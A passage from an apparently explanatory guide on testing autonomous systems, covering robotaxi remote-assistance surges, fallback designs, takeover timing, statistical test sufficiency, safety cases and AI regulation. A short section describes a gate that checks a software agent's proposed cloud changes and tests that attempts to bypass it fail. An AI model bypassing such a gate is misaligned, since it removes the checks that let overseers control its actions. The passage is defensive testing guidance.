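Outsiders cannot do this calculation for a real company. Waymo (2026) says that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. But all seven companies in a US Senate inquiry refused to disclose how often helpers step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The inquiry focused more on the delay in messages between car and helper, typically 100 to 300 ms one way, which matters little during a blackout compared with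 several minutes in a queue.

Fewer helpers may also be available than are on duty. In a letter to the same senator, Waymo explained that its agents can answer only the types of request they are certified to handle. They return to a shared pool after each request, so a blackout in one city could slow answers in others. Waymo also said that its cars resolve most requests themselves before an agent replies. If they can still do so in a blackout, queues would be shorter than in the example.

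### The fixes

Waymo changed its cars and its operations. Staff now receive an alert when cars' requests about dark traffic signals spike. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. In a wide outage, the cars may not need to contact remote assistance at all, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo also told the city that it had introduced a system for prioritising problems and given its hotline staff more training.

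In the example, halving the requests works better than doubling the staff, but it removes a check on the cars' decisions. Before dropping the confirmations, a team should replay past requests and compare what each car planned to do with what its helper advised. If helpers rejected the car's plan in one case out of 200, a fleet that crosses 7,000 dark signals a day without confirmation could make dozens of bad decisions daily.

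A fix for dark signals also does little for other surges. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in early July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. A test for this problem would have to keep many cars standing for hours and count how many still had enough charge to reach a depot. On 31 March 2026, over 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at once in the Chinese city of Wuhan, trapping some passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026), so overload may not have been the cause, but such a stop still leaves a hundred cars needing help at the same time.

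California adopted new rules for driverless-car companies on 28 April 2026. Companies must respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and must direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They must also report each immobilised car and whether several stopped at once. But the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that a car counts as immobilised only if somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away, so the great majority of the 1,593 stops in the blackout would not appear in the reports.

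### Load tests for helpers

A company can use simulated cars to test the remote staff who assist its self-driving cars. The simulated cars send recorded requests to the staff, who answer them with their usual tools. The testers double the number of requests, then double it again, and later disconnect one support centre at the busiest hour. Waymo says that if one of its four centres fails, the others take over automatically, which is worth checking when the others are already busy.

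The test has to score the helpers' answers as well as their speed, as with a served model. The Senate report cites a federal investigation into a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus after a helper gave it incorrect information. Tired or hurried helpers may make more such mistakes, so testers should include some requests where the right answer is for the car to stay stopped.

| Part of the test | Example of a pass criterion |
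|---|---|
| Four times the usual requests | No car waits in a traffic lane for more than two minutes, or the fleet stops taking trips within ten minutes |
| Wrong answers from helpers | No more than on a quiet day |
| 30 emergency calls in one hour | A trained person answers each within 30 seconds |
| Loss of one support centre | Waiting times return to normal within five minutes |
| Suspension of service | 95% of cars are out of traffic lanes within 20 minutes |

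The last criterion is included because suspending the service does not clear the streets. The city's reports peaked in the two hours after Waymo stopped taking passengers.

San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with each fleet, and to have companies test them in joint exercises with the city. These exercises can reveal problems that a company's own test would miss. For example, the fire department may have an old hotline number, or its crews may need to use the street where the company plans to park its cars. The company should repeat the tests before each large expansion, because a result for 800 cars is weak evidence of how the plan would work for 1,600.

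## Testing the fallback

When a robotaxi waits for a remote helper who never responds, what it does next is its fallback. Fallbacks rarely run, so a defect in one can go unnoticed for months and then appear just when another part has failed. Testers therefore have to trigger the fallback deliberately, many times and in difficult locations.

### Four steps

In a fallback, the system detects that it has passed a limit, selects a response, carries it out with the parts that still work, and then recovers.

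If the system does not detect that it has reached its limit, the other fallback steps never start. A car that does not recognise a closed lane, for example, will not respond by pulling over before it. In November 2026, Waymo again recalled robotaxis that had driven into closed freeway lanes (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

The right fallback response depends on where the vehicle is and on the fault. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* gives two examples. A motorway car with a minor sensor fault may steer to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged front lidar may have to halt immediately.

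A common fallback for drones is to fly back to where they took off. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026), a search for logic flaws in open-source drone software, found that this mode uses the stored home position without checking it and can lead a drone into restricted airspace. In another case, two recovery actions that were each reasonable on their own kept a drone moving back and forth between two no-fly zones.

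A fallback response can use only the parts of the system that still work. A drone that has lost GPS, for example, has to land before its position estimate drifts outside the cleared area.

Recovery after a fallback gets the least attention. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for a car to start a minimal risk manoeuvre, from flash ice and power failure to passengers who interfere with the controls. EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave its stopped position only after a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for how the car should then rejoin traffic, and no rules at all for what happens if the cause remains.

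### Common designs

| Design | Example | What tests should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover controller | A simple program brakes when the learned planner steers towards a wall | A switch that comes too late |
| Limited mode | The car drives at 30 km/h after losing a camera | A speed still too high for the remaining sensors |
| Pull-over or landing | A truck stops on the hard shoulder | A shoulder that is missing or occupied |
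| Handover | A driver takes the wheel | A person who responds late, wrongly or not at all |
| Abstaining or undoing | An agent declines a task, or restores the files it moved | Actions left half finished |

The best-known takeover design is the *Simplex architecture*. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller that typically brings the system to a halt, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally designed the architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. The two controllers need not do the same job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller is less capable so that engineers can analyse it and predict its behaviour.

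This is attractive for learned components because nobody has to prove that the neural network is safe. The hard part is instead the monitor, which has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), safe switching depends on how well engineers know the states from which recovery is possible.

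The monitor can also switch back once the system is safe and stable, as in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). If it uses the same threshold in both directions, the car may change modes repeatedly. To prevent this, a car that leaves normal driving at 11 mm/h of rain might return only after ten minutes below 8 mm/h. Testers should hold the rain close to 11 mm/h and count the switches.

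Pull-overs have worked on real roads for some years. The trucking company Kodiak publicly demonstrated one in 2022 (Butcher, 2022, *Kodiak Robotics demonstrates safety fallback system*), but a successful demonstration is weak evidence that the fallback would work on a road with no shoulder.

### A time budget

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its monitor takes 0.5 seconds to detect a problem, and the car then brakes at 4 m/s².

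distance = speed × time to notice + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

distance = 20 × 0.5 + 400 ÷ 8 = 60 metres

If fog or a failed long-range sensor limits the car's view to 50 metres, the car cannot stop within that distance and would hit an obstacle at the edge of its view at about 9 m/s (32 km/h). According to the formula, the highest speed from which it can stop within 50 metres is 18.1 m/s (65 km/h).

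The table gives the top speed, rounded down, for other cases with 50 metres of clear view. The car might only be able to brake at 2 m/s² on a slippery road or with part of its brakes lost.

| Time to notice | Braking at 4 m/s² | Braking at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 65 km/h | 47 km/h |
| 1 s | 59 km/h | 44 km/h |
| 2 s | 48 km/h | 38 km/h |

Both figures in the budget have to come from tests of the fallback itself. A team that measures braking with everything working will set the speed limit too high if the fallback has to use a weaker backup brake.

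### Triggering it at the worst moment

Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, built SaFUZZ, a tool that does this for drones. It waits until a simulated drone reaches a chosen state, such as take-off, then injects a mode change after a set delay. In one test, an operator interrupted the take-off by switching to a mode in which the drone should stop and hover.

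| Delay before the switch | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| 0.05–1 second | 20 of 20 |
| 1–5 seconds | 13 of 20 |
| 5–10 seconds | 0 of 20 |

All 13 failures in the middle row occurred while the autopilot was still in its standard stabilised mode. Once the mission software took over, the same command worked every time. A team that tested the switch only in steady flight would have missed the fault.

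A drone that ignores the operator fails this test, even if it completes its mission perfectly. Chambers and colleagues also count a run as invalid, rather than a pass, if the drone never reached the intended state.

For a robotaxi, bad moments include halfway through a lane change, on a level crossing, and while a passenger is getting out.

### Triggering it with a second part broken

*RouthSearch* (2025) describes a drone with badly set control parameters. When the researchers ordered it into Brake mode, which should stop it as soon as possible, it circled endlessly. Brake mode set the target speed to zero but relied on the same badly tuned controller to reach that speed.

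A list of 20 single faults gives 190 possible pairs. A team could start by testing pairs in which the second fault affects something the fallback needs, such as the brakes, the remaining camera or the radio link to a helper.

### Checking for shared causes

A monitor is of little use if it fails together with the system it monitors. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), copies of a learned component remain vulnerable to correlated faults and faults in their common design. This is a reason to use different algorithms or sensors. Kröger and Brettin draw the same lesson from nuclear power, where plants cannot reach extremely low failure rates just by adding more emergency diesel generators, so they also need generators of different designs.

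Testers can measure how many misses the main system and its fallback share. Suppose a main detector and a monitor each miss 20 of the same 1,000 pedestrians. If the misses were unrelated, they would probably have none in common. If 12 are shared, the monitor finds 98% of all pedestrians but only 40% (8 of 20) of those the main detector misses, and the second figure measures how well it works as a fallback.

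The team should also disable shared parts one at a time, as in the sensor tests, and check that the monitor still raises the alarm. If cutting one cable disables both the monitor and the system it checks, the car needs another way to stop.

### Missed and needless activations

A fallback can fail to start when the system needs it, or start when nothing is wrong. One way to prevent needless activations is to wait for the warning signs to persist. ArduPilot, an open-source drone autopilot, confirms a crash only after the signs have lasted at least two seconds, according to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025). Waiting is cheap for a drone that is already on the ground, but expensive for a moving car. Made-up results for the car in the time budget might look like this:

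| Signs must last | Needless activations per 1,000 hours | Missed, of 200 injected faults | Distance to stop from 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 40 | 0 | 52 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 | 2 | 60 m |
| 2 s | 0.5 | 9 | 90 m |

The longest wait misses more faults because an intermittent fault keeps resetting the timer. With the shortest wait, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would make 400 needless stops daily, any of which could block a road or cause a rear-end crash. The first row shows zero misses, but the true miss rate could be as high as 1.5%.

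A staged response avoids some of this conflict. The car can slow down at the first sign of trouble and stop only if the sign persists. A false alarm then causes little disruption, and the car has already slowed if the trouble is real.

### Monitoring the operating limits

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor has to signal, while the car is driving, that conditions have moved outside the stated limits. Some monitors check variables such as rain, speed and location. Others, like the detectors of unfamiliar input described earlier, compare the learned component's input with its training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) warns that the two kinds of limit do not always match. For example, a car can be within its 11 mm/h rain limit while its pedestrian detector is failing on people in dark coats.

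*Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) combines evidence from the road with results from earlier tests. One version compares the lane markings and landmarks the car detects with those on a stored map, and uses a Bayesian network to estimate whether the car has left its operational design domain.

An example with invented numbers shows why the earlier tests help. Suppose the lane detector fails 0.5% of the time on dry days and 10% of the time on rainy nights. Its output disagrees with the map in 80% of cases when it has failed and in 2% when it is working. On a dry day, a disagreement means a 17% chance that the detector has failed:

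(0.005 × 0.8) ÷ (0.005 × 0.8 + 0.995 × 0.02) = 0.17

On a rainy night, the same calculation gives 82%. The car might reasonably keep driving in the first case and slow down in the second.

Sun tried the approach in a simulator and on recordings from a real shuttle bus. These tests support the idea but don't show how often such a monitor would miss a limit across a large fleet. A team can find out for its own cars by driving them across each limit in both directions and recording how long the monitor takes to respond. It should also count the times the monitor reported no problem while perception was failing.

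### Timing a handover to a person

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on drivers who take over from an automated car. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The table converts some of the review's figures into distance travelled at 20 m/s.

| Figure | Time | Distance |
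|---|---|---|
| Average of the study averages | 2.72 s | 54 m |
| Time commonly allowed in experiments | 7 s | 140 m |
| Slowest study average | 19.79 s | 396 m |

In the time budget above, the car covers its 50 metres of clear view in 2.5 seconds, before an average driver has started to act. Handing control to the driver therefore cannot be the fallback for an obstacle that appears at that distance, so the car has to brake by itself.

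Averages are also a poor basis for a limit, because a minority of drivers take far longer than the rest. Dense traffic slows drivers too. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Studies recommended allowing 5 to 15 seconds, which left drivers about six seconds on average after taking over. Allowing much more is not always safer, since drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

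*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a test that other teams could copy. Each participant in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology took over control nine times, across three levels of traffic and three side tasks. The car signaled for a takeover seven seconds before it would reach a crash on the road ahead. Each signal came after only 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving, so a team copying the test should add much longer drives in which people have time to get bored.

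Sample size limits what such a test can prove. If 60 people all take over within ten seconds, as many as 5% of drivers might still need longer. Some runs should have a driver who never responds, to check that the car then stops itself.

The test should continue after the person takes control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads from cars with driver assistance. The drivers often stepped in without a request. In 2,031 events, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. Where drivers braked, the danger peaked about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off on average. Some of this is inevitable, because a car that is closing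 in keeps doing so until the brakes take effect. But a test that ends when the driver touches the pedal would still miss the most dangerous moment.

A helper's quick answer can also be wrong. According to Koopman (2026), a mistaken reply to a robotaxi's query, saying that a stopped school bus had no active signals, led the car to pass the bus.

### Is a short trip to safety easier to assure?

Koopman and Wagner argue that once their hand-written monitor has shut down the learned software, the car needs an automatic way to reach safety, because nobody can count on a passenger who has stopped paying attention. This "safing mission" lasts only a few seconds, until the car reaches the roadside or stops in its lane. They argue that simpler and cheaper equipment can do it, because the task is simple and little else is likely to fail in that time.

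A backup that fails once every 1,000 hours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during an hour's drive, but only about a 1 in 360,000 chance during a ten-second stop.

The backup has to be working when the stop begins. If it can break at the same rate while idle, and technicians check it once a week, it has about an 8% chance of already being broken when the car needs it. An hourly self-check reduces this to about 0.05%. Testers should plant hidden faults in the backup and see whether the self-check finds them.

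The argument also depends on the stopped car being safe, which it often isn't. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from public records. During a storm in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as intended but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the traffic lanes of North Beach and could not clear the road. In the San Francisco blackout, cars caused the jams by stopping to ask for help.

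Passengers can be at risk too. Gioino reported that Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan stalled on overpasses and elevated roads. The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. Nobody was hurt, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of cars being hit from behind. In Phoenix in January 2026, a Waymo stopped on light-rail tracks as a train approached, and its passenger got out, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1541*.

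A few seconds may therefore not be long enough for the trip, although Koopman and Wagner are right that it is easier than full driving. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) does not count stopping without analysing the surroundings as a minimal risk manoeuvre. A 2022 article from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, proposes a ranking of stopping places that includes an active lane, narrow and wide shoulders, a parking lot and the front of a hospital emergency department. After the blackout, Stanford CIS published a renewed call for a minimum standard that a car paused in an active lane would not meet.

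A team can survey its routes to work out how long the trip has to be. In this example, the backup drives at 10 m/s.

| Where the main system fails | Distance to an acceptable stop | Time the backup must drive |
|---|---|---|
| City street with parking bays | 40 m | 4 s |
| Motorway with a hard shoulder | 150 m | 15 s |
| Bridge with no shoulder | 1,500 m | 150 s |

A backup designed to drive for ten seconds is adequate only on the city street. The team can build one that drives for longer, or keep its cars off the bridge. Kröger and Brettin suggest keeping cars off any road where an emergency stop would end in an unacceptable place, even if the cars can otherwise handle the road.

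A good stopping place for a self-driving car can become dangerous as traffic changes. The remote operator may then have to choose between leaving the car there and moving it with a known fault. If the operator moves it, the connection may drop or the car may swerve into a faster lane. Tests should therefore include the journey away from the stop, with the operator's connection cut halfway through.

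### Refusing and undoing for software agents

An agent can often abstain safely before it acts. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate that checks each change an agent proposes to the cloud systems it manages before the change takes effect. The gate enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement about whether a change is sensible remains probabilistic. A team should test the enforcement and the judgement separately. Every attempt to bypass the gate should fail. For the judgement, the team should measure how often harmful changes are approved and how often harmless ones are refused.

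Undoing an action is harder to test. Suppose the folder-tidying agent moves duplicates to a holding folder and can put them back. The team stops the agent after each step, runs the undo, and compares the result with a copy made beforehand. With 12 steps and 50 folders, that makes 600 runs. In some runs, the team should also fill the disk before the undo starts or interrupt it partway. In others, a user should edit a file after the agent has moved its duplicate, because an undo that restores the whole folder from an old copy would overwrite the edit.

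Nobody can reliably undo a sent email or a payment that the recipient has spent. The agent has to stop before taking such actions, so the team should trigger the fallback just before the final call and check that nothing went out.

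## Deciding whether the testing is enough

The booking test produced no duplicate bookings in 160 runs, but that result is still consistent with a true rate of about 1.9%. A team that needs to show a lower rate has to run more tests, choose them better or find other kinds of evidence. It then has to use the evidence to make an argument that someone outside the team can check.

### How many clean runs are enough

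If a system fails in a share p of its runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 runs, a team needs 30,000 runs without a failure. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7 ÷ n, where n is the number of runs.

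| Runs | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% |

If the team changes the software to fix a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier runs tested a different version.

A test that allows no failures can reject a good system. If the requirement is at most one failure in 10,000 runs, a system that fails once in 100,000 is ten times better than required, but it has only a 74% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. A test that allows up to three failures in 78,000 runs supports the same claim, and this system would pass it 99% of the time. The team has to choose the number of allowed failures before testing starts.

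A bad system can also pass by luck. A version that fails on average once in 10,000 runs has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-run test. If a team tries 20 such versions, planning to release one that passes, it has a 64% chance of finding one. The team should therefore retest its chosen version on new data and report how many versions it tried.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose a team has 30,000 images, with 100 images of each of 300 pedestrians. If misses on the same pedestrian have a correlation of 0.5, the images are worth only about 600 independent ones:

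30,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 594

With no misses, the upper bound is then about 0.5%, or 50 times the figure for independent images.

### Why ordinary driving takes so long

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the US research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the US had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had no higher rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h) would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

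A fleet of 3,000 vehicles, about the size of Waymo's, would need five months at the same pace. So mileage is less of an obstacle than it was in 2016, but the result would apply only if the software didn't change during those five months.

Evidence about bad conditions builds up more slowly. If 5% of driving is in rain, cars have to drive 20 times as many miles in total to collect 275 million rainy ones. That is 5.5 billion miles, which would take the larger fleet more than eight years. If a third of the rainy miles are at night, collecting 275 million miles on rainy nights takes 60 times as many in total. A team can collect rainy miles faster by sending cars wherever rain is forecast, but it then has to report those miles separately, because they make up more of the total than they would in normal service.

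### Covering pairs of conditions

A team can also need fewer tests if it chooses combinations of conditions carefully. Suppose the robotaxi's crossing test has five factors with four levels each:

- Rain: none, light, moderate or heavy
- Light: day, dusk, a lit street at night or an unlit one
- Speed: 20, 30, 40 or 50 km/h
- Lens: clean, dusty, wet or scratched
- People near the crossing: 1, 5, 20 or 50

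There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, but 16 tests are enough to include every pair of levels. In the grid below, the three digits in each cell give the levels of speed, lens and people, in that order.

| | Day | Dusk | Lit street at night | Unlit street at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No rain** | 1-1-1 | 2-3-4 | 3-4-2 | 4-2-3 |
| **Light rain** | 2-2-2 | 1-4-3 | 4-3-1 | 3-1-4 |
| **Moderate rain** | 3-3-3 | 4-1-2 | 1-2-4 | 2-4-1 |
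| **Heavy rain** | 4-4-4 | 3-2-1 | 2-1-3 | 1-3-2 |

For example, 2-3-4 means 30 km/h, a wet lens and 50 people. Each pair of levels from different factors, such as a scratched lens and 20 people, occurs in exactly one test. No smaller set can cover all the pairs, because rain and light alone have 16 and each test covers only one of them.

Testing pairs of conditions matters because many failures need only one or two conditions. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined reported failures in several kinds of conventional software and found that one condition or a pair was enough to trigger between 70% and 97% of them, depending on the software. This range may not hold for learned components, which can respond to smaller differences than those between the levels in a test grid.

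The 16 tests cover only 160 of the 640 combinations of three levels. Covering all 640 takes 64 tests. Each test also needs many runs, because a pedestrian detector's result is a rate. If the team ran each of the 16 tests with 300 different pedestrians and the detector missed none, they would have 4,800 results and an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate in each test.

A failed test doesn't identify the cause, because it contains ten pairs of factor levels. To find it, the team can return one factor at a time to its easiest level and repeat the test until the failure disappears.

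### Testing dangerous cases more often

*Importance sampling* means testing dangerous cases more often than they occur in real life, then giving each result less weight to correct for this. The weight is:

weight = share of cases on the road ÷ share of cases in the test

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in 1 of every 1,000 crossings. The team makes this half of its 10,000 simulated crossings, so each of these runs has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. If 100 of the 5,000 runs end in a collision, the estimated rate over all crossings is:

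100 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000

Random sampling would need about five million crossings to produce the same 100 collisions.

The estimate depends on the figure of 1 in 1,000. If the situation occurs in 1 of every 200 crossings, the collision rate is five times the estimate. Even if none of the other 5,000 runs ends in a collision, the upper bound on their collision rate is 0.06%, which is 30 times the estimated rate from hidden pedestrians. The team has measured the danger from hidden pedestrians well but has shown little about the safety of ordinary crossings.

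O'Malley describes a method by Feng and colleagues that partly addresses this. It ranks scenarios by how often they occur and how difficult they are, and builds a library of the most important ones. Testers draw some scenarios from the library and others at random from outside it. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a later method, in which AI-controlled road users learn to create dangerous situations for the car being tested. This made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulated driving.

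A scenario library can also become outdated when the car changes. O'Malley warns that even small differences in software or hardware can give two cars very different sets of dangerous scenarios, so a library built for one may miss the other's worst cases.

### Checking a simulator against reality

Simulation makes it practical to run many tests, and the team knows exactly which faults it caused, whereas road records seldom show which error came first. Pan and colleagues summarise an experiment in which researchers injected errors into a simulated car's object detection and localisation. A statistical model in which an error in one part could trigger errors in others fitted the results better than models that treated each part's errors as independent.

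A million clean runs in a simulator put the failure rate in that simulator below about 3 in a million. They say nothing about the road until the team has compared the two. It can begin by running the same tests in both places. Made-up results for the pedestrian detector might look like this:

| Rain | Misses on the track, of 1,000 | Misses in the simulator, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 9 |
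| 5 mm/h | 14 | 13 |
| 10 mm/h | 31 | 28 |
| 20 mm/h | 118 | 41 |

This simulator is useful in rain up to 10 mm/h, but at 20 mm/h it reproduces only about a third of the misses. The team has to measure the misses in stronger rain on the track, or improve the simulated rain and compare again on new recordings.

Even if the detector misses a similar number of pedestrians on the track and in the simulator, it may miss different ones, such as children on the track and people with umbrellas in the simulator. The team should therefore recreate individual scenes and check whether the detector misses the same pedestrians in both. It also has to compare braking distances, sensor delays and other road users' reactions, because a collision depends on all of them.

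Simulator errors can make a car seem safer or more dangerous than it is. If a simulator leaves out the spray from lorries, a car may pass a test that it would fail on a motorway. If simulated pedestrians walk through parked vans, the car will have collisions that could never happen on a real road. A search for the worst cases makes these false collisions more common, because it concentrates on whatever produces collisions, including faults in the simulator.

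One way to check a driving simulator is to recreate situations in which the real car failed on the road or track and see whether the simulated car fails too. Suppose a team recreates 40 such situations and the simulator reproduces 30 of the failures. The ten it missed matter more than the 75% match rate. If all ten involve standing water, the simulator's results cannot support any claim about how the car handles standing water, however many clean runs it produces.

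### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case connects a claim about safety to the evidence for it. For the robotaxi, the main claim might be that it can carry passengers safely on chosen city streets in up to 11 mm/h of rain. That holds only if the car can detect pedestrians in time, recognise when the rain exceeds the limit and reach a safe place to stop, and if the company has enough helpers for a bad day. Each of these smaller claims needs its own evidence and an explanation of why that evidence is enough.

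Pan and colleagues call this kind of case a reliability case and fill one in for the California disengagements described earlier. The table adapts their headings to the crossing.

| Heading | California disengagements | Robotaxi at a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Driving on public roads under the state's testing rules | Stopping for pedestrians |
| Operating limits | California roads, December 2017 to November 2019 | Up to 50 km/h and 11 mm/h of rain |
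| Definition of failure | Leaving autonomous mode, which is not a crash | Missing a pedestrian at the 50-metre point |
| Measures | Events per mile, and the change each month | Misses per 1,000 pedestrians in each band of rain |
| Evidence | Reports that companies must file | Track, simulator and road results for one software version |
| Monitoring | Monthly events compared with miles driven | Late detections per 1,000 km |
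| Limits of the evidence | Ignores differences between vehicles and excludes collisions | Few wet nights and no snow |

Pan and colleagues advise engineers to write the case before they give a system more autonomy. The row on limits is easy to leave out, but reviewers can use it to see what the claim doesn't cover.

Tests are only part of the evidence. O'Malley describes a safety case that also rests on good design methods and a company's safety management and culture. These can reveal problems that driving seldom does. For example, a wiring diagram can show that the brakes and their monitor share a fuse, even though the car might drive for years before that fuse blows.

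Combining the evidence also requires checking whether results depend on each other. In the fallback example, the detector and monitor missed the same cases 30 times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. A reviewer should question any multiplication of failure rates in a safety case unless the team has measured how often the parts fail together.

### How a reviewer finds the gaps

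Counts of failures mean little without exposure, the amount of use during which the failures occurred. Suppose a company reports 12 dangerous events in dry weather and three in rain, and only 5% of the miles were driven in rain. Per mile, dangerous events were almost five times as common in rain. Pan and colleagues say that collections of incident reports can help engineers classify causes, but cannot give failure rates without exposure figures.

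An average can hide a condition in which the system is unsafe. When the retrained pedestrian detector got worse in rain, for example, the overall miss rate didn't show it. A reviewer can find these conditions by asking for a table that breaks down every result by condition and gives the number of runs for each. An empty row may mean that nobody tested that condition.

An average can also hide how serious the failures are. Pan and colleagues use this measure of risk:

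risk = chance of a violation × average severity when one occurs

Suppose one booking agent makes a bad payment in 1% of tasks and loses £10 each time, while another does so in 0.1% of tasks and loses £2,000 each time. The second makes a tenth as many mistakes but loses an average of £2 per task, compared with 10p for the first. A few very large losses may account for most of the risk and never appear in a short test.

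Many test reports cover one stress at a time. A detector might miss 2% of pedestrians in rain and 2% at night, but 15% on a rainy night, well above the 4% you would get by adding the two rates. The reviewer can list pairs of stresses that often occur together, such as a storm and a surge in requests for help, and check whether each pair was tested. If a pair was not tested, the team can test it or exclude it from the operating limits.

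The reviewer should also check that the results come from the version of the agent the company wants to release. Pan and colleagues note that a comparison of agents can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty or the judge that scores them, so a safety case should give the version of the test as well as the version of the agent.

### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act has the broadest scope of the current rules. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their working lives. They must cope as well as possible with errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The article doesn't set an acceptable failure rate or a required number of tests.

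These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the delay allows time to finish the technical standards. Companies that follow the published standards will be presumed to comply.

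Article 15 mostly does not apply directly to robotaxis and drones, because the Act leaves them to separate EU laws on vehicles and aviation. An agent that books flights is probably not high-risk under the Act, so its developer may have no legal duty to run the tests described here.

#### International rules on automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that these systems must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers need audited safety management and must show that their test tools, including simulators, are credible. They must also monitor their vehicles after release and report on performance. UN News said the rules would probably enter into force about a month after adoption.

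The package includes UN Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses and lorries in countries that approve vehicles before sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It also includes a global technical regulation for a wider group of countries, among them the US. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft of that global regulation. The draft made the safety case central and required manufacturers to describe the operational design domain (ODD), including weather and lighting. Authorities could ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests if they doubted the evidence. The draft had no numerical pass marks, and required, for example, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

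The vote does not change US law by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must notify the forum if it cannot. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

#### US federal and California rules

The US has no federal performance standard for automated driving, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has started work on one. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA wants to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them before the current presidential term ends. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said a manufacturer should be able to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements.

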